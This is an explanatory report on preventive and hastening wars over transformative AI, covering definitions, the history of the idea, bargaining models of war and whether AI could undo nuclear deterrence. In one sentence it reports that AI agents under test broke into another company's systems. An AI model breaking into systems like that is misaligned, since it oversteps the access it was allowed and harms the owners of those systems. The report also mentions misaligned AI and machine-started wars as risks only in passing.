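# Wars to Prevent or Hasten Transformative AI

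## What kinds of war are meant

A war to prevent or hasten transformative AI is one that a government starts because of how it expects AI to change the balance of power. Nobody has fought one. A government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI might attack while it still can, and a government that expects to gain that power itself might use force to get it sooner or to keep it. Burdette and Demelash examine both motives in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND.

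The likelihood of such wars depends on how important AI turns out to be. If it is only about as important as the jet engine, it is hard to see why any government would risk a major war over who gets it first. Many of the terms used in this subject therefore describe how large AI's effects might be and how quickly they might come.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because it is defined by its effects, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. The industrial revolution is a good comparison because it shifted power as well as wealth. By 1842 Britain could defeat China on China's own coast, even though China had many times Britain's population.

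Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though writers differ on how capable it must be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each contributor uses their own definition. Most of these definitions share the idea of a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person could, over a general range of work and with some autonomy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance on most cognitive tasks at least as good as that of the most competent humans. A government using the looser definition may conclude that its rival has nearly reached AGI well before a government using the stricter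 one does.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. The route from AGI to superintelligence that most worries strategists is an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better systems, which then do the research better still. Progress that would have taken human researchers decades would take far less time. Whether this can happen, and how quickly, is disputed. If it can, a short early lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

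A state starts a preventive war because it would rather fight now than fight or give way later, when its rival will be stronger. The state that expects to lose relative power is called the declining state, and the one that expects to gain it is called the rising state, though the declining state can still be much the stronger of the two when it attacks. One standard explanation for preventive wars is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but the bargain fails because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep it. A preemptive war, by contrast, begins because one side believes that the other is about to attack.

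The usual examples are two Israeli attacks. In June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Writers usually call that attack preemptive, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to strike. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it feared would one day yield a weapon, and writers usually call that attack preventive. Everyday speech uses "pre-emptive" for both, as do people who write about AI. A reader of *Great Power Conflict*, a 2021 forum essay labelled "No longer endorsed", told its author that a scenario about a rival's future power belonged under "preventive". The author agreed and made a correction, but in the scenario the fearful state still "attacks preemptively". Governments also have a reason to blur the distinction, because claiming to have forestalled an imminent attack sounds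 much more like self-defence.

The term "preventive attack" is broader than "preventive war" and covers any use of force or sabotage, including war, that aims to stop or delay a rival from growing stronger. A cyberattack that ruined a rival's most important AI system would count even if the rival didn't respond with force.

### Four aims

A government could go to war over transformative AI with any of four aims.

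1. To stop a rival's AI project. A government learns that its main rival is perhaps a year from superintelligence, concludes that it will be at that rival's mercy afterwards, and attacks the project.
2. To stop everyone from building superintelligence. A coalition that thinks superintelligence would endanger all of humanity, whoever built it, bans it worldwide and uses force against a country that carries on building.
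3. To keep a monopoly after winning one. A state that alone has superintelligence sees a second state getting close, and uses its lead to disarm that state before it arrives.
4. To reach transformative AI sooner. A state that is short of advanced chips seizes the territory where a neighbour makes them, or fights to stop someone else from seizing it.

In the third of these, an AI monopoly means that only one state has AGI or superintelligence. What a state needs in the fourth is mainly compute, the hardware and capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Taiwan is an obvious concern because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and his co-authors expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war.

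A war to stop a rival and a war to enforce a worldwide halt could look identical from the outside, because the attacker would strike the same data centres in both. They differ in what the attacker does afterwards. A state that only wanted to stop its rival can continue its own AI project, and very likely will. A state that wanted a worldwide halt has to stop its own project too, and convince the country it has just attacked that it has done so.

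A war to keep a monopoly is also preventive in the strict sense, though here the side that is ahead in AI attacks because it fears losing its lead. *The Singleton Paradox*, a 2023 article in a US Marine Corps University journal, describes a hypothetical war of this kind between those who already have a dominant AI and those still trying to build one. The fourth aim fits the word "preventive" least well, because a government that invades for chips wants to gain something and may not particularly fear decline. But a government can easily have both motives, and might seize the factories mostly so that its rival could not.

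### Wars that fall outside

A war is not about transformative AI merely because armies use AI in drones and targeting, as they already do. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), a short paper that is one of the earliest on the subject, made this distinction. They thought automated weapons did not greatly disturb the balance between leading militaries, because a state slightly behind in drones could still deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones. That argument depends on the secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with unacceptable damage. They thought an intelligence explosion mattered militarily because it would produce new capabilities of every kind so quickly that a rival only a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind. They thought a gap that wide was far more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely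 disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

This report also excludes wars that machines begin. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper distinguishes a war in which a state uses a superintelligence to seek global domination from one that a superintelligence wages on its own behalf, and warns that the first could turn into the second. The report covers wars waged by states only where the prospect of AI is the reason for fighting.

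In a nearer version of the machine-made war, a government hands its launch decisions to software. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a June 2026 report from AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to do this, and that the danger comes from people whom AI pushes towards war through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think a weaker state that was losing ground might find the idea attractive. In most of these cases, AI makes a war about something else more likely. The exception is the arms race, where the two sides can be fighting over AI itself.

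### Where the idea came from

Early writing on the subject was more about arms control than war. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) discussed a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow the approach to an intelligence explosion and others who thought competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. Some of the skeptics pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman asked how the case of intelligent software differed.

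The paper with Armstrong two years later developed that comparison further. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If similar gaps separated the first states to reach an intelligence explosion, the leader might make its monopoly permanent, with far less money and far fewer deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949. Treaties also looked hard to enforce, because a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any punishment, unlike a state that breaks a nuclear agreement. One could easily conclude that rivals would have to act beforehand.

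Cadets and staff at West Point had reached a different conclusion. In a footnote to a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers recalled asking them whether the US military might try to prevent the creation of such AI because of the dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a forum essay, quotes the footnote at length. The essay also reports that a friend warned its author that talk of an AI arms race might start one earlier, and that the author privately asked people for their views before posting.

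In an excerpt from *Singularity Rising* (2012) that Miller posted under the same forum essay, an American president gives orders to his generals in a series of scenarios. In one, he has them bomb China's AI research facilities because the Chinese are on track to finish a few months ahead, and he plans to promise China very good treatment afterwards if it does not retaliate. In another, he orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs. His advisers put the chance that a Chinese AI would exterminate mankind at 20%, his spies cannot find the project, and he reasons that a war that kills over a billion people would still improve humanity's odds. He admits that he would be willing to lie to the Chinese about the danger even if their AI were as safe as his, so long as the lie helped his side win. The Chinese premier therefore cannot tell whether the president is trying to save the world or stop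 a rival, and perhaps the president cannot tell either.

Miller's scenarios require AI to improve very fast. In his review of the book, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson objected that Miller considered only the case in which a human-level AI makes itself vastly superior within weeks, days or hours, and that his arguments did not support so short a timescale. Weapons development takes time and resources, and Hanson compared the lone AI that out-invents everyone to a James Bond villain who out-engineers the world's defence industry from a private island. If Hanson is right, no president faces such a deadline, and the case for the thousand bombs is much weaker. A slower shift in power could still frighten a government, but the government would have time to respond in other ways.

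*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) then gave a formal model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each with a reason to finish first even if that meant sacrificing some safety. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" into wide use, and later writers on war often cite the book. Rendall and his co-authors draw on it for the observation that states have gone to preventive war when they feared that a rival could gain such an advantage, and for the view that a state would be especially likely to risk such a war if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

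For some years after that the literature stayed thin. In 2021 *Great Power Conflict* reported finding "almost nothing" on how AI might cause a war between great powers. Interest returned with the race between the United States and China. In June 2024 *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner in his series Situational Awareness, argued that whoever led on superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to win. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In 2025 policy researchers began to ask how other states would respond if one publicly raced for a decisive weapon. Some answered with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening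 to sabotage them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), weighs the claim. RAND published its working paper on preventive attack the same year, and its September collection with Perry World House includes a chapter by Karl Mueller on ways to avert attacks on AGI projects.

### Why the question became concrete

The two leading countries in AI development, the United States and China, are nuclear-armed rivals in dispute over Taiwan. In September 2026 the New York Times quoted President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although Rendall and his co-authors, writing that autumn, did not think China was yet set on racing to superintelligence. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms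 control agreement. Meanwhile, the technology has moved some way towards what Shulman and Armstrong imagined. AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering that goes into new AI, which Rendall and his co-authors consider arguably an early stage of the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Forecasts still vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have come down quickly since then, many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists. Miles Brundage, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, set a lower bar than the survey and expected AI to manage most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas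 must go through procurement and production before they have any effect, so the power AI brings might come well after the AI itself.

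## How an expected shift in power can make war rational

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 30 to each side on average (half of 100, less 20), so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 30. Many splits do, and it is hard to see why sensible governments wouldn't settle on one.

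In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) thought that most explanations of war missed this puzzle. An explanation has to identify what prevented a peaceful deal. It isn't enough that a government expected to gain more from war than it would lose, because the other side could have offered it as much without fighting. The lack of a world government to keep the peace isn't enough either. Fearon set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the harm, though he thought both mattered in practice. That left three reasons why rational governments might fail to agree: private information, indivisible stakes, and commitment problems.

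### What can prevent a bargain

Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate both. Before the war of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's military. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply said its forces were better than that, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. AI may give governments more to hide. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that satellite images can show a rival's data centres but not which algorithms are running inside them.

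Some stakes, such as a throne, also seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubted that this caused many wars, because states can take turns, draw lots or offer something else in compensation. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if two states have equal chances of winning an indivisible prize by war, both would do better to toss a coin for it, which gives them the same odds and destroys nothing. But the loser of the toss can still go to war. Powell compared this with arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can ignore the ruling. He therefore counted indivisible stakes as another kind of commitment problem.

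Powell also thought that private information was a poor explanation for some wars. Through most of the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims and readier to fight. If ignorance had been the main cause of the war, learning more should have made war less likely. A government that obtains an accurate report on a rival's AI project may likewise find its worst fear confirmed. Delaney favours transparency on balance but concedes that it could backfire in this way.

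In a preventive war, the deal fails because of what the rising state will be able to do later. In Fearon's version, the declining state fears the peace that it will have to accept, whereas in the usual version it expects a stronger rival to attack. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain.

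Germany and Austria-Hungary had the same fear in 1914. They expected Russia to grow much stronger, and a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking either of them. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to break that promise because Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy. Fearon thought such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. This explanation doesn't require any country to have misunderstood another or wanted war for its own sake.

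The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain no bargaining power and neither state would need to fight now. It can't, because once power has shifted, it will be better off giving way than fighting.

### The condition for war

A simple model shows how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, where a period is the time the shift takes. Either state can go to war instead, and the winner keeps the whole prize for good. The declining state wins with probability p if it fights now and p′ if it fights after the shift. War reduces its payoff by c in every period from then on. It values a benefit next period at d times the same benefit today, with d somewhat below 1.

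If we count everything as an average per period and d is 0.9, the first period makes up a tenth of the total (1 − d) and all later periods together make up the other nine tenths (d).

1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c.
2. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, which adds 1 − d.
3. After the shift, the rising state has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting at that point, which is p′ − c. If that is less than zero, the declining state will give way without a fight and get nothing. These later periods therefore add d × max(0, p′ − c).

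So the declining state fights now if

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p′ − c).

The rising state may sincerely promise more than this for the later periods, but the declining state has to consider what its rival will want to do once that rival is stronger. This version combines Fearon's bargaining with Powell's treatment of the losses from war. Fearon counted those losses once, while Powell assumed that war destroys a share of everything that comes afterwards. Powell's assumption is more realistic for a nuclear war.

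The table shows four cases with d = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair of countries.

| Later chance of winning (p′) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Best value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | War |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | War |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

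The rising state can concede enough to prevent war if the declining state's chance of winning will fall by only five percentage points, but if it will fall by ten, even handing over the entire prize in the first period isn't enough. In the last case the decline is enormous, but war is so destructive that fighting now is worth almost nothing, so the declining state does slightly better by accepting one good period and then submitting.

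The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps, one per period, and that war costs 0.2. The total loss is the same as in the third row, but now there is no war at any step. The rising state has to give its rival three quarters of the prize in the first period and a little less in each later period, which it can do because these shares are less than the whole prize. But if the whole fall happens so quickly that the first period counts for only a hundredth of the total (d = 0.99), waiting is worth 0.01 to the declining state, and even the ruinous war in the last row becomes worth fighting. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion would take weeks or decades.

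The results also depend on how hard the rising state would bargain once it was stronger. The condition above assumes that it would extract every concession it could. Powell's own limit is less pessimistic. A rising state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might keep a promise to give up anything beyond that, because war would be costly for it too. Suppose that war would also cost the rising state 0.2 in every period. In the third row, fighting after the shift would be worth 0.75 to it (0.95 less 0.2), so it could leave its rival 0.25. Waiting is then worth 0.325 to the declining state, which is enough to prevent the war in that row. With these numbers, some bargain can prevent war unless the declining state's later chance of winning falls below about 0.02.

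A decisive strategic advantage would remove even this protection. A state that could disarm its rival at no cost could take the entire prize by force, so it could not credibly promise its rival any share. Delaney, like Shulman and Armstrong, thinks treaties would not restrain such a state, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. He thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. Many people would put the chance much lower, and it depends heavily on what AI could do against nuclear weapons.

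Powell shows that the same mechanism also applies to preemptive war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps negotiating shifts power to its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. This would matter for AI if a surprise attack on an AI project worked much better than an expected one. A government able to launch such an attack would then take a risk by negotiating instead.

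### Does AI fit the model?

In the model, power passes directly from one state to another. In the United States, however, companies build the most advanced AI, and their research doesn't become military power until the government buys systems that use it and manufacturers produce them. If procurement and production are as slow as the sceptics expect, the shift looks more like the nine small steps than the single collapse.

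Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, answer that the distinction between the companies and the government may matter less than it seems. The American government can buy what the companies make, and has already offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million. It may also become more closely involved with them, and a rival may believe that the ties are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the superhuman Go program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. This finding is evidence about fear more than about power, but governments decide on war by what they expect to happen, so a mistaken fear could be enough. Private ownership might also make a president's promises harder to believe, since he cannot easily vouch for companies that he doesn't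 run.

The model also keeps the prize the same size, whereas AI could make it much bigger. Suppose AI would make the prize ten times as large, but a war would leave it at its present size. With the earlier numbers, a declining state that later received 3% of the larger prize would be better off than if it had fought. A one in ten chance of receiving 30% would be worth the same on average. So a small share from the winner, or a modest chance of a larger one, could in principle remove the reason for war.

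I find no flaw in that arithmetic, but it treats wealth and power as the same thing.

 

A government that expected to be rich but powerless might not see that as a gain. Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends that states agree to share the power that comes from AI as well as the material benefits, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake. Promises about the future are also hard to believe for a reason the model leaves out, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. The people in office may change, or the same people may start to want different things once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure about several things at once, such as whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other countries, because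 the United States would then need to do much less to reassure the rival.

AI might also help states keep their promises. Cotton-Barratt suggests that rivals could have a treaty judged by an AI system that both understood, and give it enough authority to enforce its rulings. Delaney is interested in systems that would refuse to help their own country subdue others. Either could allow a bargain where none is possible today. But the weaker state would have to be convinced that the system would refuse, and that its owner could not secretly retrain it. Cotton-Barratt thinks such trustworthy systems are a long way off, and expects the danger of war to rise before they arrive.

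States may also be bargaining over a source of their power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Yet Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which a series of such concessions never leads to war, provided each changes the balance only slightly. War comes when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Under Powell's assumptions about how much war destroys, the jump has to be fairly large. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, it takes a jump of at least 25 percentage points in the chance of winning to guarantee a war.

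Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. If military power rises smoothly with compute, two states can trade chips a few at a time, and either can stop when it dislikes the result. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly beyond some threshold, the shipment that takes a country over the threshold decides the balance of power, and the other side has good reason to fight over it. Bargaining over sources of power can also prevent wars. Fearon pointed to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. A leading AI power could similarly let a rival have chips or models. It would lose part of its lead, but it might lose less than it would in a war.

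Even a state that expects to keep up may be tempted to fight if keeping up is too expensive, which Powell treats as a separate mechanism. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether, in that case, the country's duty to future generations would require it to start the war at the best available moment. A long AI race could create the same temptation if each side had to spend a growing share of its income on compute, although a country that expected AI to make it rich would find the spending easier to bear.

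### Wars that nobody needed

The argument so far assumes that a government acts as one person and calculates correctly. Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's reasoning to a period in which AI automates scientific research. He calls the danger under that assumption "fundamental instability", meaning that no peaceful arrangement exists that everyone would want to keep. He distinguishes it from "failure to navigate", in which such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. They may hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair, or the only workable deal may be too strange for them to learn to trust in time. National pride could also rule out deals that would leave everyone better off.

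Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. A dictator who expects AI to keep him in power without anyone's support has less to fear from an unpopular war. Powell formally models a similar problem, in which a ruling faction that is more likely to keep office after a victory than after a settlement may choose war, even when the country as a whole would gain more from the settlement. Rivals at home cannot credibly promise the faction a good share of the proceeds once it has lost office.

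Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably the easier danger to reduce, since better analysis and early agreements could help. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI development would also help, but he is cautious about a temporary pause, which could make the period after it more explosive, especially if some states carried on in secret. That fits the model, in which the same shift in power is more likely to cause war if it happens faster. He gives no probability for an all-out war, but says it is unclear to him whether war, misaligned AI or permanent dictatorship is the largest of the risks from AI. This is striking because war has received much less attention than the other two. However, he mostly lists ways things could go wrong, without establishing how often they would.

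### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Both would be better off cooperating, which produces the most economic growth.

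Root then adds to the games "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, then repeated play, and then the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which can often sustain cooperation because players can punish whoever breaks it. Fearon explains why this can fail. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't help them cooperate, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. A state that expected to lose everything to a rival's wonder weapon would be in much the same position.

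Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. If winning the race could also be a disaster for the winner, both sides have a reason to support nonproliferation, and cooperation becomes possible.

Root's starting point is more pessimistic than Fearon's bargaining model, in which peace is the normal outcome and only a large, fast shift in power upsets it. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, sabotage is each country's better choice whatever happens to the balance of power, so conflict is built in. Two countries could also sabotage each other's AI projects for years without going to war. Root's games are therefore better evidence about why cooperation would be difficult than about how likely a war is.

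### When declining states attack

Power shifts between states all the time, usually without war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, we still wouldn't know how often a declining power chose not to attack. Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written on preventive war since the 1980s, concluded that the preventive motive is rarely enough to cause a war by itself. Fearon agreed about 1914. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war with it, but other causes also contributed, and at the start of the crisis the leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

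Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* makes the more general criticism that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war between rational states, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If so, we should not expect the condition above to turn an estimate of AI's effects into a prediction of war, but it can still usefully show which changes make war more tempting.

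Levy's article *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions* (2011) defines "preventive war" narrowly, excluding many attacks that merely happen to weaken a rising country. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state that starts a major war is usually militarily dominant but expects a deep decline it cannot reverse. If there are several great powers, that state must be clearly stronger than the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them. If there are only two, a state that is equal to its rival, or even somewhat weaker, may also start a war.

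Applied to AI, Copeland's argument gives reasons both for and against expecting war. If the United States and China come to dominate the world as the United States and the Soviet Union once did, either might consider an attack without being clearly the stronger. But falling behind in AI may not look irreversible. Patell and Guest note that a government might expect to catch up or to find some advantage elsewhere, which would make waiting more attractive than the model suggests. To choose war, a leader would have to believe that the country was about to fall behind permanently. Burdette and Demelash, who apply a wider set of factors to three scenarios, judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms.

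Fearon doubts that AI will produce the kind of shift his model requires. In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, as its editors summarise it, he argues that AGI will give no country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or to block its missiles. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade such a rival. If he is right, a declining nuclear power would stay strong enough to refuse the worst demands, and attacking early would gain it little and could lead to its destruction.

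## Whether AI could overturn the nuclear balance

The American economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States cannot make Russia give way on the issues Russia's leaders care about most, because Russia can respond to pressure by raising the risk of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, alongside Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. A lead in AI would have the same limit unless AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate or give its owner some kind of power that nuclear weapons cannot counter. If it can do neither, losing the AI race is much less frightening, and there is much less reason to fight a war over it.

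### What AI is supposed to make possible

Since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, writers have suggested several things an AI leader might do to gain a decisive strategic advantage:

- find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them
- build missile defences that stop nearly everything the rival launches
- cripple the rival's command networks or infrastructure with cyberattacks
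- grow its economy so fast that the rival cannot keep up
- manipulate the rival's officials and public on a large scale

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself, perhaps because AI had made submarines and mobile missile launchers easy to find. They think a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner made the boldest claim about timing, that a lead of mere months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion was fast. He thought the military advantage would be "decisive even against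 nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

These writers define a decisive strategic advantage differently. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines it as the ability to disarm every other state at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Patell and Guest use a more demanding definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, which requires that a state be able to get its preferred outcome across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States came fairly close to meeting Pimpale's definition but never met Coates's. According to Winter-Levy, its leaders did not think the public would tolerate a first strike on the Soviet Union and did not want to start another war. Patell and Guest report that Coates thinks a state is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage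 from being the only one with powerful AI, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold.

In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND described the dangers of AGI more broadly, as five "hard national security problems": the sudden emergence of decisive "wonder weapons", a general shift in the balance of power, non-experts who can develop weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that themselves threaten security, and greater strategic instability. Only the first two could put one great power at another's mercy. Fearon discussed the list in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and thought those two were too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or an attack. He was more worried about terrorists with biological weapons.

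### Fearon's reply

Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's point in the 1960s that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon compares the old conflicts between major powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and the new ones to auctions, in which even a state that is losing on the battlefield can raise its bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

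Fearon doubts that AI could overturn the nuclear balance, whether by destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or by stopping all the weapons the rival launched. Such a first strike would be a one-off operation that nobody could rehearse on the real target, and thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. A national air traffic system is also very complex, but it runs every day and its operators can fix what goes wrong. AI might produce better simulations of a first strike, but nobody would have real results to check them against.

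Destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces would require near-certain success against each target. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each submarine, and it would still have to deal with the rival's silos, bombers and mobile launchers.

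The defender can also make this harder. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence cannot know the result before the order goes out. The defender can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks (air-gapping), send its orders in codes taken from printed random tables, and build decoys. If missile defences become too good, it can deliver bombs without missiles, as Russia intends to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. It could even smuggle bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs past governments that try hard to stop them.

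Fearon also expects delays before any new idea becomes a weapon. Even if AI found a way to make drone swarms highly effective, an army would have to reorganise itself around them, and officials and companies would disagree over the thousands of decisions involved. He doubts that intelligence can remove those disagreements.

He concludes that even a large lead in AI would not make a nuclear-armed country safe to invade, but this applies only if that country's forces are well prepared. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines could disarm Britain while leaving Russia and China with plenty of other weapons.

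### Could an attacker find every weapon?

Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, and the oceans are full of noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. According to Winter-Levy, AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the attacker would need an enormous number of sensors, some in waters its rival controls. It would also have to find every submarine at the same time, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through a few narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Even then, it could not have been sure of destroying them all.

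Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. They are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another, and finding them in large numbers of satellite images is the kind of pattern recognition that AI already does well. But a country can counter this cheaply, without AI as good as its rival's, by hanging netting over its roads, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster.

Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, combining all the sensor data that a disarming strike requires may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer, even a quantum one, could do it in a reasonable time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. One reason for caution is that intractability results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and rough answers can be much easier to find. But a rough answer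 is of little use to an attacker that has to destroy every submarine. Geist also thinks AI could help the hiding side by improving its deceptions.

Missile defence has a similar problem with numbers. An interceptor has less than half an hour to reach a warhead that travels at about twenty times the speed of sound and may be surrounded by cheap decoys. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

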